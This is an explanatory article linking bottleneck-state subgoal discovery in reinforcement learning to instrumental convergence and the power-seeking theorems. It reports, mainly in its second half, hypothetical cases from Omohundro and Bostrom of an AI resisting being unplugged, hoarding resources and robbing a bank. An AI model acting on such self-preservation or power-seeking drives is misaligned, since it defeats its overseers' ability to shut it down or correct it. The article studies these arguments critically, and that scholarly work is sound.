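# Bottleneck subgoals and instrumental convergence in learning agents

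## What are subgoals, options and convergent instrumental goals?

A bottleneck state is a situation that many efficient routes between other situations pass through. The standard example is a doorway. Suppose a household robot is in one of two rooms joined by a single door, and it has to water a plant, fetch a cup, shut a window and empty a bin in the other room. These errands are unrelated, but the robot must get to the door before it can do any of them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, often use bottleneck states as subgoals, which are intermediate states that an agent learns to reach on the way to something else.

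Philosophers and AI safety researchers have their own account of intermediate goals, called instrumental convergence. Their usual examples are survival and money, which would help an agent with almost any final goal (a goal it has for its own sake). The doorway also serves many unrelated goals, but an agent has no reason to accumulate doorways, and a robot that doesn't need to enter the other room has no use for one. This raises the question of whether reaching the doorway is the same kind of goal as getting money or surviving.

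### States, policies and the transition graph

Reinforcement learning usually models an agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). In the version that Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, set out, time runs in steps. At each step the agent perceives the state s of its environment and chooses an action a. The environment then pays a number, the reward, and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less:

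V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward counts for nine tenths as much if it comes one step later. An agent with γ near 1 is farsighted, while one with γ near 0 considers little beyond its next reward. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state.

In this model, only the rewards represent the agent's final goal. Without them, the model describes what the agent can do and which states it can reach. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) call this a rewardless MDP in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. One can then consider many different goals in the same environment and ask which states are useful for most of them. The answer depends on the goal distribution, which is the probability one assigns to each goal.

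Most methods for finding bottlenecks simplify further by working on a transition graph. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, defines this as a graph in which each state is a node and an edge runs from s to s′ whenever at least one action has some chance of taking the agent from s to s′ in a single step. The graph doesn't record how large that chance is, so an action that works once in a thousand tries produces the same edge as one that never fails.

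A graph of nine states can represent the doorway example. It has two rooms of four states each (a1 to a4 and b1 to b4) and a door, d. All the states in a room are adjacent to one another, so the agent can cross a room in one move. The door is adjacent only to a4 and b4.

| State | Adjacent states |
|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3 | the other three states of room a |
| a4 | a1, a2, a3, d |
| d | a4, b4 |
| b4 | b1, b2, b3, d |
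| b1, b2, b3 | the other three states of room b |

Every path between the rooms passes through a4, d and b4, but d has fewer neighbours than any other state on the map. Some measures count routes, such as betweenness, which is the share of shortest paths that pass through a state. Others measure what the agent can do from a state. Turner and colleagues' POWER averages the best return obtainable from a state over many possible goals, and empowerment is the amount of information an agent's actions can carry about its future state. These measures may not agree on how highly to rank a doorway such as d.

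The map cannot represent survival, because every move on it is reversible. It would need a terminal state, one that every action leads back to, to stand for the agent's destruction or shutdown. It would also need more states to represent money, because being in a1 with ten dollars is different from being in a1 with nothing. In an MDP, being in a doorway and having a bank balance are both part of the state, but the agent leaves the doorway behind when it moves on and keeps the bank balance. The distinction isn't sharp, because a possession can also be a bottleneck. Klissarov and colleagues give as a second example of a bottleneck a key that a video-game player must pick up to unlock a door to further levels.

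### Options, in two senses

A policy over single actions chooses afresh at every step, which is a laborious way to describe crossing a building. Sutton and colleagues therefore introduced a larger unit, the option. An option is a skill with three parts:

- an initiation set, I, which contains the states where the agent may start the skill;
- a policy, π, which selects actions while the skill runs;
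- a termination condition, β, which gives the probability that the skill stops in each state.

One example is an option for opening a door. The agent can start it only where a door is present. Its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option stops when the door is open. In general, an option ends after each step with a probability given by β, and the agent then selects another. A single action also counts as an option, one that always lasts exactly one step.

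The word "option" causes confusion because it has two senses. Sutton and colleagues chose it to replace older terms such as "macro-actions" and "subcontrollers", and they meant it as a generalisation of "action". In writing about power-seeking, "options" has its everyday sense. When Turner and colleagues write that an agent has more options in one state than in another, they mean that more courses of behaviour are open to it there. An agent can have many options in this everyday sense without having learned any skills, or have many skills and still be in a dead end. It is safest to use "option" only for the skill and "available choices" for the everyday sense.

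The definition of an option does not require a goal. Many methods add one, and Klissarov and colleagues call the result a subgoal option. The option is trained with a subgoal reward, which is internal to the agent and separate from the environment's reward for the whole task. For a bottleneck b, the subgoal reward is typically 1 in b and 0 everywhere else, the option stops at b, and the agent may start it from any state. On the nine-state map, an option built this way for d would take the agent from a1 to a4, then to the door, and stop. A higher-level policy decides when to use the option and what to do afterwards. The option's training is the same whether the agent needs to reach b2 or b3.

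An agent can pass through a state without having it as a subgoal. Any agent that learns the quickest way from a1 to b2 will go through d, even if it learned by trial and error over single actions and nothing in its policy distinguishes d from the states on either side. An observer who sees only the path cannot tell whether d is a subgoal.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

The argument for instrumental convergence starts with the final goal and works backwards. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

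The standard example is a chess robot. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, supposes that the robot's utility function (the score by which it ranks outcomes) rewards only winning games against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so any future in which somebody unplugs it scores very low, and a robot that maximises its expected score will form the subgoal of preventing this. By the same reasoning, it will try to get computing power to search for good moves and money to pay for chess books and tutors, although its utility function doesn't directly reward either. Omohundro groups these drives into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement, and calls them "instrumental subgoals", so the two literatures share the word "subgoal". Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalls that the reasoning was simple enough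 for a nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends, but that some members of lecture audiences objected angrily.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that achieving certain things would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. In the language of MDPs, a convergent instrumental state is one that, when reached, raises the chance of achieving any of a wide range of final goals.

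Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that people feel and sometimes resist. His counterexample is filing a tax return. This is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would interfere with much else, but no one would say that people have a drive to do it. Filing a tax return resembles the doorway much more than the chess robot's self-defence does, because many different plans require it and a person can forget about it once it is done.

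The same paper distinguishes what an agent values for its own sake, or finally, from what it values only as a means. Humans often seem to place some final value on their own survival. An artificial agent might place none on it, but would still have a reason to keep existing if its goal lay in the future and it could help achieve it. Bostrom also expects agents to protect their final goals from change but to revise their subgoals routinely as they get new information. For example, if a builder cut a second, more convenient door through the wall, such an agent would stop heading for the old one.

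Even the convergent values on Bostrom's list hold only under certain conditions. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own, and one that can't expand easily may find that gathering more resources isn't worth the effort. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of the brain that helped it get there. Convergent instrumental goals are therefore not always things to accumulate and keep, so this can't be what distinguishes them from bottlenecks.

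The phrase "a wide range of situations" gives a better way to distinguish bottlenecks from convergent instrumental goals. The door on the nine-state map serves many goals, but only in that building and only for an agent whose goal lies on the other side. If the robot is moved to a different house, knowing how to reach d no longer helps it, but the charge in its battery is as useful as before. Survival and money are convergent across goals and, to a large extent, across environments, whereas a particular bottleneck is convergent across goals only within one environment. Only something more general, such as a skill for finding and using doors wherever they are, would begin to meet both of Bostrom's conditions.

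### Being useful and being pursued

Bostrom's thesis contains an inference, which the philosopher David Thorstad pulls apart. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, names its two halves as follows:

- **Goal realization:** there are several things that would increase the chance of an agent's final goal coming about, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal pursuit:** there are several things that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue.

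Many later writers state instrumental convergence only as goal realization, then assume or argue that goal pursuit follows. Thorstad thinks goal pursuit is much harder to establish. Goal realization is a claim about what would serve an agent's goals, whereas goal pursuit is a prediction about what the agent will do, and agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many projects, but it does not follow that Thorstad, who also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, would rob a bank tomorrow if there were no risk of getting caught.

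In Omohundro's 2013 piece, the drive for resources leads a chess robot to harmful activities, including bank robbery. The two writers reach opposite conclusions about bank robbery because they start from different agents. The robot's utility function contains only chess, so nothing in it counts against stealing money. Omohundro also builds much of the conclusion into his definition of an agent. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes an intelligent system, whether it consists of neural networks or theorem provers, as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. For such a system, it is a short step from goal realization to goal pursuit. Thorstad notes that it may not be obvious that artificial agents are well modelled as having goals and optimising them. Whether they are depends on the systems people actually build.

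Thorstad criticizes the argument that AI systems will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Showing that they will pursue power as a goal is not enough to support this argument, because an agent can pursue a goal to a limited degree. Most people, for example, pursue money only to the extent of hoping for their monthly pay.

Goal realization is easy to establish for the doorway, since the map shows that an agent in room a with a goal in room b has to reach d. The problem in Thorstad's bank example hardly arises, because walking through a door seldom requires the agent to give up anything else it values. There is still a gap between usefulness and pursuit, but here it exists because a learning agent starts out without the map. Bostrom makes a related qualification, that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental values. A program that has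 just begun to explore a maze recognises very little, and until it has learned that the door leads to reward, the door's usefulness has no effect on what it does.

### Where the two literatures met

In 2002, some years before Omohundro's paper, *Q-Cut* by Menache, Mannor and Shimkin gave a learning agent a way to find doorways by itself. They tested it on simple two-room mazes, in which the agent started somewhere in the left room and earned a reward for reaching a goal in the right one. The algorithm builds a graph from the transitions the agent has experienced and looks for bottlenecks, the narrow places that separate well-connected regions. Menache and colleagues described these as "accumulation" nodes, "where many paths coincide". The algorithm then trains an option to reach each bottleneck, using an artificial reward placed there. This was meant to speed up learning, because an agent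 that can go straight to the doorway spends less time wandering around the left room.

Turner and colleagues linked bottleneck states to instrumental convergence in the survey of related work at the start of their paper, which proves theorems about power-seeking. They define an action as instrumental to an objective when it helps achieve that objective, and as convergently instrumental when it helps with a range of objectives. Their example is avoiding death in an Atari game, which helps both an agent trying to complete the game and one trying to satisfy its curiosity. They then write that Menache and colleagues "identify and navigate towards convergently instrumental bottleneck states".

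That single sentence comes with no argument, but it is correct about the doorway under the definition Turner and colleagues use. Their definition requires usefulness for a range of objectives but omits Bostrom's requirement of a range of situations, which a particular door does not meet. The sentence goes somewhat further than the experiment. Each two-room maze had one rewarded goal, so the tests showed that the passage was useful for that goal. It would also have been useful for any other goal in the right room, but the algorithm did not need to check this.

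"Navigate towards" needs care because it implies that the agent is pursuing a goal. Agents running *Q-Cut* do pursue bottlenecks, because Menache and colleagues wrote a rule that finds these states and rewards a skill for reaching them. Omohundro's robot instead adopts subgoals after working out how they would help it play chess. The *Q-Cut* agent never has to work this out for a bottleneck, so its behaviour is weak evidence about whether an agent without such a rule would settle on the same subgoals.

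## How do agents find bottleneck states, and which goals do the methods assume?

A doorway helps only agents that need to enter the next room, so a program that finds doorways, such as the one by Menache and colleagues, must assume something about agents' goals. Some methods use the single goal that the agent is learning to reach, others count trips between all pairs of states, and a recent one generates random rewards. The choice affects which states qualify as bottlenecks. It also determines how closely a bottleneck resembles a convergent instrumental state, because a state that helps with one goal may help with no others.

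### Bottlenecks on the way to one goal

McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic discovery of subgoals in reinforcement learning using diverse density*, used a program that picks out states that are common on an agent's successful trajectories (the sequences of states it passes through) but not on its unsuccessful ones. Simply counting visits would favour states near the starting point, which the agent crosses whether or not it succeeds. The designer decides what counts as success. Şimşek (2008) explains in *Behavioral Building Blocks for Autonomous Agents* that McGovern and Barto defined it as reaching a goal state within a certain number of steps.

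All the successful trajectories therefore lead to the same goal. If the house has another door, to a room without the goal, the program will not find it, even if that door would be useful for other tasks. Şimşek regards this as a fundamental limitation. The method also has a practical limitation, because the agent has to reach the goal at least once, and typically many times, before the program has enough successes to compare. By then, the agent has already done much of the exploring that the subgoals were supposed to make easier.

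*Q-Cut* needs less experience because it uses the connections between states. It selects a source state s and a target state t, then finds the minimum cut between them, which is the set of transitions with the smallest total capacity whose removal would leave no route from s to t. The capacity of a transition from i to j is the number of times the agent has made it, divided by the number of times the agent has visited i.

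Suppose an agent wanders at random over the nine-state map, and the program chooses a1 as the source and b2 as the target. From a4 the agent moves to d about one time in four, so that transition has a capacity of about 1/4. The transition from d to b4 has a capacity of about 1/2, and the three transitions from b4 into the rest of room b have a total capacity of about 3/4. The cut with the lowest capacity is between a4 and d. *Q-Cut* then takes d, the state on the far side of the cut, as the bottleneck.

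The agent's goal enters this procedure through t. In the two-room mazes, Menache and colleagues set t to the rewarded goal and s to a random state in the left room, because they wanted the bottlenecks on the agent's path from start to goal. But the program also checks the quality of each cut before it accepts it, and here the assumption about goals is different. If the cut divides the states into two sets, Nₛ and Nₜ, its quality is

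Q = |Nₛ| · |Nₜ| / A

where |Nₛ| and |Nₜ| are the numbers of states in the sets and A is the number of transitions that connect them. Menache and colleagues chose this ratio to favour a small number of bottlenecks between two regions of substantial size. It can also be read as a statement about goals. The product |Nₛ| · |Nₜ| is the number of ways to pick a start on one side and a destination on the other, so Q is the number of such trips for each connecting transition. Counting each two-way link once, the cut between a4 and d scores 4 × 5 / 1 = 20, while a cut that isolates a1 scores only 1 × 8 / 3, or about 2.7. The program searches with one goal in view, but it rejects bottlenecks that would serve few other trips.

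In the one-passage maze, the *Q-Cut* agent improved noticeably within two or three episodes (an episode is one run from start to goal). McGovern and Barto's method took about 25 episodes to produce a significant improvement in the same maze.

### Many goals, or none

Instead of relying on one goal, Stolle and Precup (2002) took trajectories from a number of tasks, each with its own start and goal, and chose the states that the agent visited frequently as subgoals. The goal distribution is explicit because it is the one from which the designer draws the tasks. However, Şimşek and Barto (2008) point out in *Skill characterization based on betweenness* that the agent must already have found the optimal policy for many different tasks before its visits to each state can be counted.

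Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto (2004), in *Local Graph Partitioning as a Basis for Generating Temporally-Extended Actions*, tried to define subgoals without reference to the agent's goal or reward, as states that lie between two densely connected regions. They argued that these states would also be useful for other tasks in the same environment, because reaching a doorway helps "regardless of what the agent needs to do in the other room". This is very close to a statement of instrumental convergence, and it appeared some years before Omohundro's paper on AI drives. But the argument depends on the agent having something to do in the other room. A definition based on connections alone will identify the doorway even when every task is on the agent's side of it.

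Their algorithm, L-Cut, looks for cuts in small samples of experience. In the version that Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto (2005), in *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning*, tested, the program builds a graph from the agent's latest 500 or so transitions and divides it into two blocks, A and B, so as to make the following quantity small:

NCut = cut(A, B) / vol(A) + cut(B, A) / vol(B)

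Here cut(A, B) is the number of transitions from A to B, and vol(A) is the number of transitions that start in A. The first term estimates the probability that an agent in block A will be in block B one step later. If the agent makes 250 moves from each of two rooms and crosses the doorway once in each direction, NCut is 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. Finding the best division exactly is computationally hard, so L-Cut approximates it.

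One good cut is weak evidence, because a short walk through an empty room can also produce two clusters with few transitions between them. L-Cut therefore repeats the procedure on fresh samples. It accepts a state as a subgoal only if the state appears in enough graphs (the threshold was ten) and lies at the edge of a good cut in more than a quarter of them. In a two-room maze, it identified exactly one subgoal in each of 50 trials: the doorway in 34 and a state next to it in the other 16.

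Because L-Cut works locally, it can identify states that a program dividing the whole graph may miss. Şimşek and colleagues give the example of leaving one's house, which connects two regions of a person's life but would probably not be part of a cut through everything that person could ever do. The agent's goal still influences L-Cut indirectly. Şimşek and colleagues note that NCut estimates the chance of crossing under the agent's current policy, and in their two-room maze the agent was learning to reach one particular corner. If an agent's task rarely takes it near some other door, L-Cut has little data for finding that door.

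### Betweenness and its weights

Şimşek and Barto later put the assumption about goals into the formula itself. They argue that a doorway is a good subgoal because it lies between many starting points and destinations, and that dividing a graph into regions detects this property only indirectly. Their measure of how pivotal a state v is can be written as

B(v) = Σ (σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ) · wₛₜ

The sum runs over all pairs of a start s and a destination t, where s, t and v are three different states. The terms are as follows:

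- σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t;
- σₛₜ(v) is the number of those paths that pass through v;
- wₛₜ is the weight given to trips from s to t.

The fraction is 1 if every shortest path from s to t goes through v, 0 if none does, and in between if several paths tie for shortest and only some go through v. A path's length is the sum of the expected costs of its transitions.

If all the weights are equal, B(v) is the standard network measure called betweenness. If the agent can also get from any state to any other, B(v) can be turned into a probability by dividing it by (n − 1)(n − 2), the number of ordered pairs of states that leave out v when there are n states. For a given pair, σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ is the chance that a randomly chosen shortest path from s to t passes through v. The normalised B(v) averages this chance over all the pairs, so it is the probability that a random shortest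 path between two randomly chosen other states passes through v.

For example, suppose four states, north, east, south and west, are arranged in a square. A trip from north to south can go through either east or west, so east gets a credit of 1/2 for that trip and 1/2 for the trip back. The other four trips that neither start nor end at east are between neighbours and need no intermediate state. Dividing east's total credit by the six trips gives a normalised betweenness of (1/2 + 1/2) / 6 = 1/6.

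Trips that begin or end at v don't count towards B(v), so an agent that wants to be in v for its own sake adds nothing to the score. B(v) measures only how useful v is as a means, which fits the idea of an instrumental goal well.

The weights represent the assumed distribution of goals. Using equal weights amounts to assuming that the agent is as likely to want any one state as any other. Şimşek and Barto include weights so that the measure can reflect a particular reward function or a probability distribution over possible ones. If wₛₜ is the probability that the agent starts in s and wants to get to t, then B(v) is the probability that it will pass through v on the way between two other states. For two rooms with a single door, ignoring trips that start or end in the doorway, the door's score is the share of trips that go from one room to the other. With the same layout, the score is 0.1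 if one trip in ten crosses between the rooms and 0.9 if nine in ten do.

A weight on a pair of states can only express a goal of the form "get from s to t by the shortest path". An agent that receives a little reward in each of several states, or more reward the longer it stays in one, has no single destination t. Costs also help determine which paths are shortest, so two reward functions with different costs can have different shortest paths on the same map. One would then have to compute the measure for each reward function and average the results. Şimşek and Barto give no general method for turning a distribution over reward functions into weights. Their examples use either equal weights or a weight of 1 for trips that end in a win and 0 for all others.

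*Grounding subgoals in information transitions* also starts from a family of goals on a fixed transition graph, but it measures how much the agent needs to know about its current goal to choose its next action. Subgoals are the states where new information about the goal becomes relevant. On the nine-state map, an agent going from a1 to a goal in room b can reach b4 knowing only that its goal is in that room. At b4 it needs to know which state it wants, because the routes to different goals separate there. The method therefore suggests b4 as a subgoal for trips in that direction.

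### Where betweenness peaks

Şimşek and Barto choose as subgoals the local maxima, which are the states that score at least as high as all their immediate neighbours. Every finite map has at least one. An empty square room has one at its centre, where routes between opposite sides tend to cross, so a subgoal under this definition need not be a narrow passage.

Şimşek, in a fuller version of the study, located the maxima in six environments:

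| Environment | States | Where betweenness peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms: a maze with seven doorways | 623 | The squares on either side of each doorway |
| Shortcuts: an open grid with two long-range links | 400 | The four squares at the ends of the links |
| Towers of Hanoi: a puzzle with five disks on three pegs | 243 | Positions that allow the largest disk to move, then lesser peaks for smaller disks |
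| Playroom: a room of objects to manipulate | 755 | Situations next to a change in the light, the music or a toy monkey |
| Taxi: a driver who collects and delivers passengers | 404 | Pick-ups, deliveries and two squares where walls restrict movement |
| Tic-Tac-Toe: noughts and crosses | 296 | Positions from which the agent can set up a fork |

The peaks in Rooms are beside the doorways rather than in them. To see why, take two rooms of N squares each, joined by one doorway square. There are N² pairs with one square in each room, and every trip between them uses the doorway. The square just inside the left room is on the way from the other N − 1 squares of that room to the doorway and the N squares beyond it. This makes (N − 1)(N + 1) = N² − 1 pairs, one fewer than the doorway has. But the inside square is also on the way for some trips within its own room, which puts it slightly ahead.

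In Playroom, the agent uses an eye, a hand and a marker to operate a light switch, a ball, a bell and a music button. The button works only when the light is on, and a monkey becomes frightened if the bell rings while music is playing. The transition graph falls into six clusters, one for each possible combination of light, music and monkey. Betweenness peaks at the states where one cluster meets another. An agent trained to reach these states would learn to turn on the light or frighten the monkey, skills very similar to those earlier researchers had specified by hand.

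The Taxi result shows that goals can affect the calculation even when all the weights are equal. A new passenger appears after every delivery, so any trip from one job to the next has to include a delivery, and the highest peaks are at these points. The peaks reflect the task the designers intended, which they built into the transitions between states. If the driver could abandon a passenger at any time, deliveries would be less clearly bottlenecks.

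Tic-Tac-Toe is the example that depends most on the weights. A fork is a position with two ways to complete a row, only one of which the opponent can block. Şimşek and Barto gave a weight of 1 to paths that end in a win for the agent and 0 to all others. They found ten local maxima from which the agent could immediately create a fork, as well as some trivial ones from which it could immediately win. Many winning games pass through the positions that lead to forks, but an agent that wanted to draw or lose would have no reason to seek them. These bottlenecks are useful across many ways of achieving one goal, which is a much weaker kind of convergence than Bostrom had in mind.

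### Why cuts miss shortcuts and forks

On a grid with one extra link between two distant squares, many shortest paths use the link, so the squares at its ends have high betweenness. But the agent could still walk from any square to any other without the link, and a program that divides the grid in two also has to cut through a long row of ordinary squares. Şimşek and colleagues give an example of a cut that crosses the link. The squares along the cut's border include the two at the ends of the link and 20 others, and the cut itself doesn't show which two matter.

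L-Cut can often find the shortcut because a short stretch of experience may cover only the areas around its two ends. In the small graph built from that experience, the shortcut is then the only connection between those areas, like a doorway between two rooms.

Tic-Tac-Toe presents a different difficulty because its positions don't form two crowded regions with a narrow passage between them. Every move fills a square, so the positions spread out from the empty board in rings, one for each round of play. The positions that allow a fork are special because of where the paths through them lead, and a cut based only on connections doesn't reflect this.

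Movement penalties can also create bottlenecks that graph cuts cannot find. Şimşek and Barto built a grid without walls, where each move carried a penalty of 0.001 on one type of surface and 0.1 on the other. The routes with the lowest total penalty converged on two places that acted as doorways. Graph partitioning did not pick out these places because they arose from the penalties, not from the connections between states. Two earlier algorithms that Şimşek and Barto ran on the grid, including L-Cut, found fewer than 0.05 subgoals per trial, scattered at random.

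A cut finds states that an agent must pass through to get from one region to another, while betweenness also counts states that only make the trip shorter. Betweenness fits Bostrom's thesis better, because the thesis requires only that something raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal. Money is more like a state that shortens the trip than one the agent must pass through, since most goals that money helps with can be achieved another way with more trouble.

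### Do these subgoals help with unforeseen goals?

Şimşek and Barto tested this directly in Rooms, Shortcut and Playroom. They gave each of three agents 100 tasks in each environment, with the goal of each task chosen at random from all the states. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.001 for every move. The first agent had only single actions. The second also had skills for reaching the peaks of betweenness. The third, a control, had the same number of skills as the second, available from the same number of states, but with random subgoals.

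The agent with betweenness skills learned much faster than the agent with only single actions. The random skills controlled for the possibility that any skill that carries an agent a long way speeds up exploration. They sometimes helped, but by much less, which indicates that most of the benefit came from the choice of subgoals. Şimşek got similar results with 500 random tasks in each of four environments, including Towers of Hanoi.

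The test has two limitations. Şimşek and Barto drew the goals uniformly, which amounts to weighting them equally, so the results do not show how the skills would perform if most goals lay in one corner of the map. They also gave the agent complete skills from the start, with optimal policies for reaching the subgoals. The experiment measures how useful the skills are once the agent has them, but not the effort of finding and learning them. For Klissarov and colleagues, the central question for the whole field is whether the benefits of a learned hierarchy outweigh the effort of discovering it, and over how long.

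The evidence from the other two environments comes from single tasks. In Taxi, the agent with betweenness skills again did better than the control. In Tic-Tac-Toe, Şimşek and Barto created one skill that aimed for any of the ten fork positions, rather than a separate skill for each subgoal, because the opponent's moves make it almost impossible to reach any particular position. They gave the skill a high initial value so that the agent would try it often. The agent received more reward with this skill than without it, but there was no control group, because it was unclear what a comparable random skill would be.

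Computing betweenness exactly requires the whole graph, which a learning agent doesn't have at the start, but an incomplete graph can be enough in simple cases. Şimşek repeated McGovern and Barto's two-room experiment and calculated betweenness from the first episode alone. The state with the highest score was in the doorway or one step from it in 774 of 1,000 trials, and in 954 after the second episode. McGovern and Barto's program began looking for subgoals only after 25 episodes.

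More recent work has found skills that do better than going straight to a bottleneck. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of skill for planning. Skills trained on subtasks that respect the reward of the original task were much more likely to be useful than skills that take the shortest path to a bottleneck. A shortest path can be a poor choice if it crosses states with negative reward, and a subgoal reward of 1 at the doorway and 0 everywhere else doesn't train the skill to avoid those states. *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions* (2025) used bottleneck skills as the traditional baseline in mazes of four and nine rooms. In most configurations they did worse than a method based on eigenoptions, which are skills derived from the large-scale pattern of how an agent moves through its environment. These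 results concern which skills are most efficient, so they don't contradict the finding that a doorway is useful for many goals.

### Random rewards in place of a map

All the methods so far treat the environment as a set of separate states that a program can count. Counting becomes impractical when the state is a video-game screen or the position of a robot arm. *Learning Interpretable Options by Identifying Reward Diffusion Bottlenecks in Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026) addresses this problem with a measure called Value Power Strength. The agent learns value functions for random reward signals, and the method uses them to estimate how strongly each state affects the spread of reward through the environment.

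The measure relies on an analogy between values and electrical circuits. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation holds that the value of a state is its expected immediate reward, r(s), plus the discounted value of the state that follows. One can rearrange it as

r(s) = Σ γ p(s′ | s) [V(s) − V(s′)] + (1 − γ) V(s)

where the sum runs over possible next states s′ and p(s′ | s) is the chance of moving to s′ under the policy. Kirchhoff's current law has the same form: the current entering a point in a circuit equals the current leaving it. Reward corresponds to the current that enters at s, and value corresponds to voltage. Each term in the sum is a flow between two states, driven by the difference in their values, and the last term is a leak that represents discounting. The analogy is not exact, because current can flow both ways along a wire whereas some moves in an MDP are irreversible.

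Suppose a random reward is placed in room b and the agent wanders through both rooms. States within each room are closely connected, so their values tend to be similar. Values differ mainly between the rooms, and the flow between them has to pass through the door. If another reward is placed in room a, the flow reverses but still passes through the door. A bottleneck is a state that carries a strong flow for many random rewards, and the agent can detect it from its learned values alone, without a map.

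The method creates options that lead the agent towards or away from these bottlenecks. In tests on small mazes, a taxi task, a continuous maze called PointMaze, and Atari games, it found recognisable subgoals and substantially improved exploration.

Each random reward signal is in effect an arbitrary goal, so the method samples goals much as the power-seeking theorems do. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER is sensitive to the distribution from which the reward functions are drawn. The same caution applies here, since random rewards may look nothing like the goals an agent will have. Despite their similar names, Value Power Strength and POWER measure different things. The "power" in Value Power Strength seems to be electrical power, the energy a component dissipates, and the measure is high for states that reward has to flow through. POWER is high for states from which an agent can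 expect a good return, whether or not any other route passes through them.

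## What do the power-seeking theorems prove about bottlenecks?

Turner and colleagues use POWER to prove that, under certain conditions, most goals favour some actions over others. In the December 2020 version of their paper they also defined a bottleneck formally, but they have no theorem to support their remark that Menache and colleagues' agents head for convergently instrumental bottleneck states. The theorem that uses the definition is about which of two actions is optimal for more goals when a bottleneck isolates the choice between them.

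### POWER and optimality probability

Turner explains both measures with a small game in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal account of the theory. An agent at *start* can move to *candy* or *wait*, and from *wait* it can move to *chocolate* or *hug*. An agent that reaches *candy*, *chocolate* or *hug* stays there. The agent receives a state's reward on each step it spends there. Turner assumes each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each full set of rewards represents one possible goal.

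The POWER of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

R is a reward function drawn from the goal distribution, R(s) is the reward it assigns to the current state, and V\*(s) is the best return obtainable from s, including R(s). E is the average over the goal distribution. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the remainder into an average reward per step, which keeps POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

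At candy the agent has nothing left to choose, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one random reward. At wait it can choose the better of two random rewards. The largest of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so the POWER at wait is 2/3. The POWER at start depends on the discount rate. A shortsighted agent takes the better of candy and wait and can expect 2/3, while a farsighted one chooses among all three final states and can expect 3/4. An action seeks POWER compared with another if it leads to at least as much POWER on average, so waiting seeks POWER compared with going to candy.

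Optimality probability applies to actions:

P(s, a, γ) = Pr[ some optimal policy for R takes action a in state s ]

The probability is again over reward functions from the goal distribution. In the candy game one can work it out exactly. Let C and W be the rewards of candy and wait, and let M be the better of the chocolate and hug rewards. Waiting is optimal when (1 − γ)W + γM is greater than C. Because C is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance of this equals the average of the left-hand side:

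P(start, wait, γ) = (1 − γ) · 1/2 + γ · 2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

An agent that cares only about the next step is as likely to prefer candy as waiting. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the share of goals that favour waiting rises to two thirds, because two of the three final states are reached by waiting.

POWER and optimality probability can disagree because POWER averages how much an agent can gain under each goal, whereas optimality probability counts the goals for which an action is optimal, regardless of the margin. In 2020 Turner and colleagues called an action "robustly instrumental" if it was more likely than another to be optimal. Such an action need not be optimal for most goals, and in one of their examples it is optimal for only two in five.

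### A bottleneck that isolates a choice

Under Definition 6.3 in the December 2020 version, a state s′ is a bottleneck from s to a set of states X via action a if the agent can reach X from s, but only by taking a (or an action with identical effects) at s′.

Theorem 6.6 concerns a state s′ with two actions, a and a′, each of which is the only way into the states beyond it. Turner and colleagues compare the courses of behaviour open to the agent after each action, leaving out any that are never strictly the best for any reward function. Suppose the courses open after a include a copy of those open after a′, with only the names of the states changed. Then at every discount rate γ, a is optimal for at least as many goals as a′ and leads to at least as much POWER. If a also offers other such courses, it is strictly ahead at every γ between 0 and 1.

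For example, a robot on a porch can enter a hall with two one-way doors. The left door leads to a cell, where the robot has to stay. The right door leads to a study, where it can stay or move on to a library and stay there. If a reward function makes the left door better, swapping the rewards of the cell and the study makes the right door better, because the robot can stay in the study and collect the reward that was in the cell. The swapped reward function is as likely as the original, since the rewards are independent and have the same distribution. So at least as many goals favour the right door as the left. Some goals, such as those that put the highest reward in the library, favour the right door both before and after the swap, so they have no counterpart that favours the left. For a farsighted robot, two thirds of goals favour the right door and one third favour the left.

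This argument doesn't compare entering the hall with staying out of it. Suppose the porch also leads to a garden with ten benches, and the robot can stay on any of them for good. With thirteen places to end up, a farsighted robot goes to the garden for 10/13 of goals, through the right door for 2/13 and through the left for 1/13. The hall is still a bottleneck for everything behind it, and Theorem 6.6 still holds, but for most goals the robot has no reason to go there.

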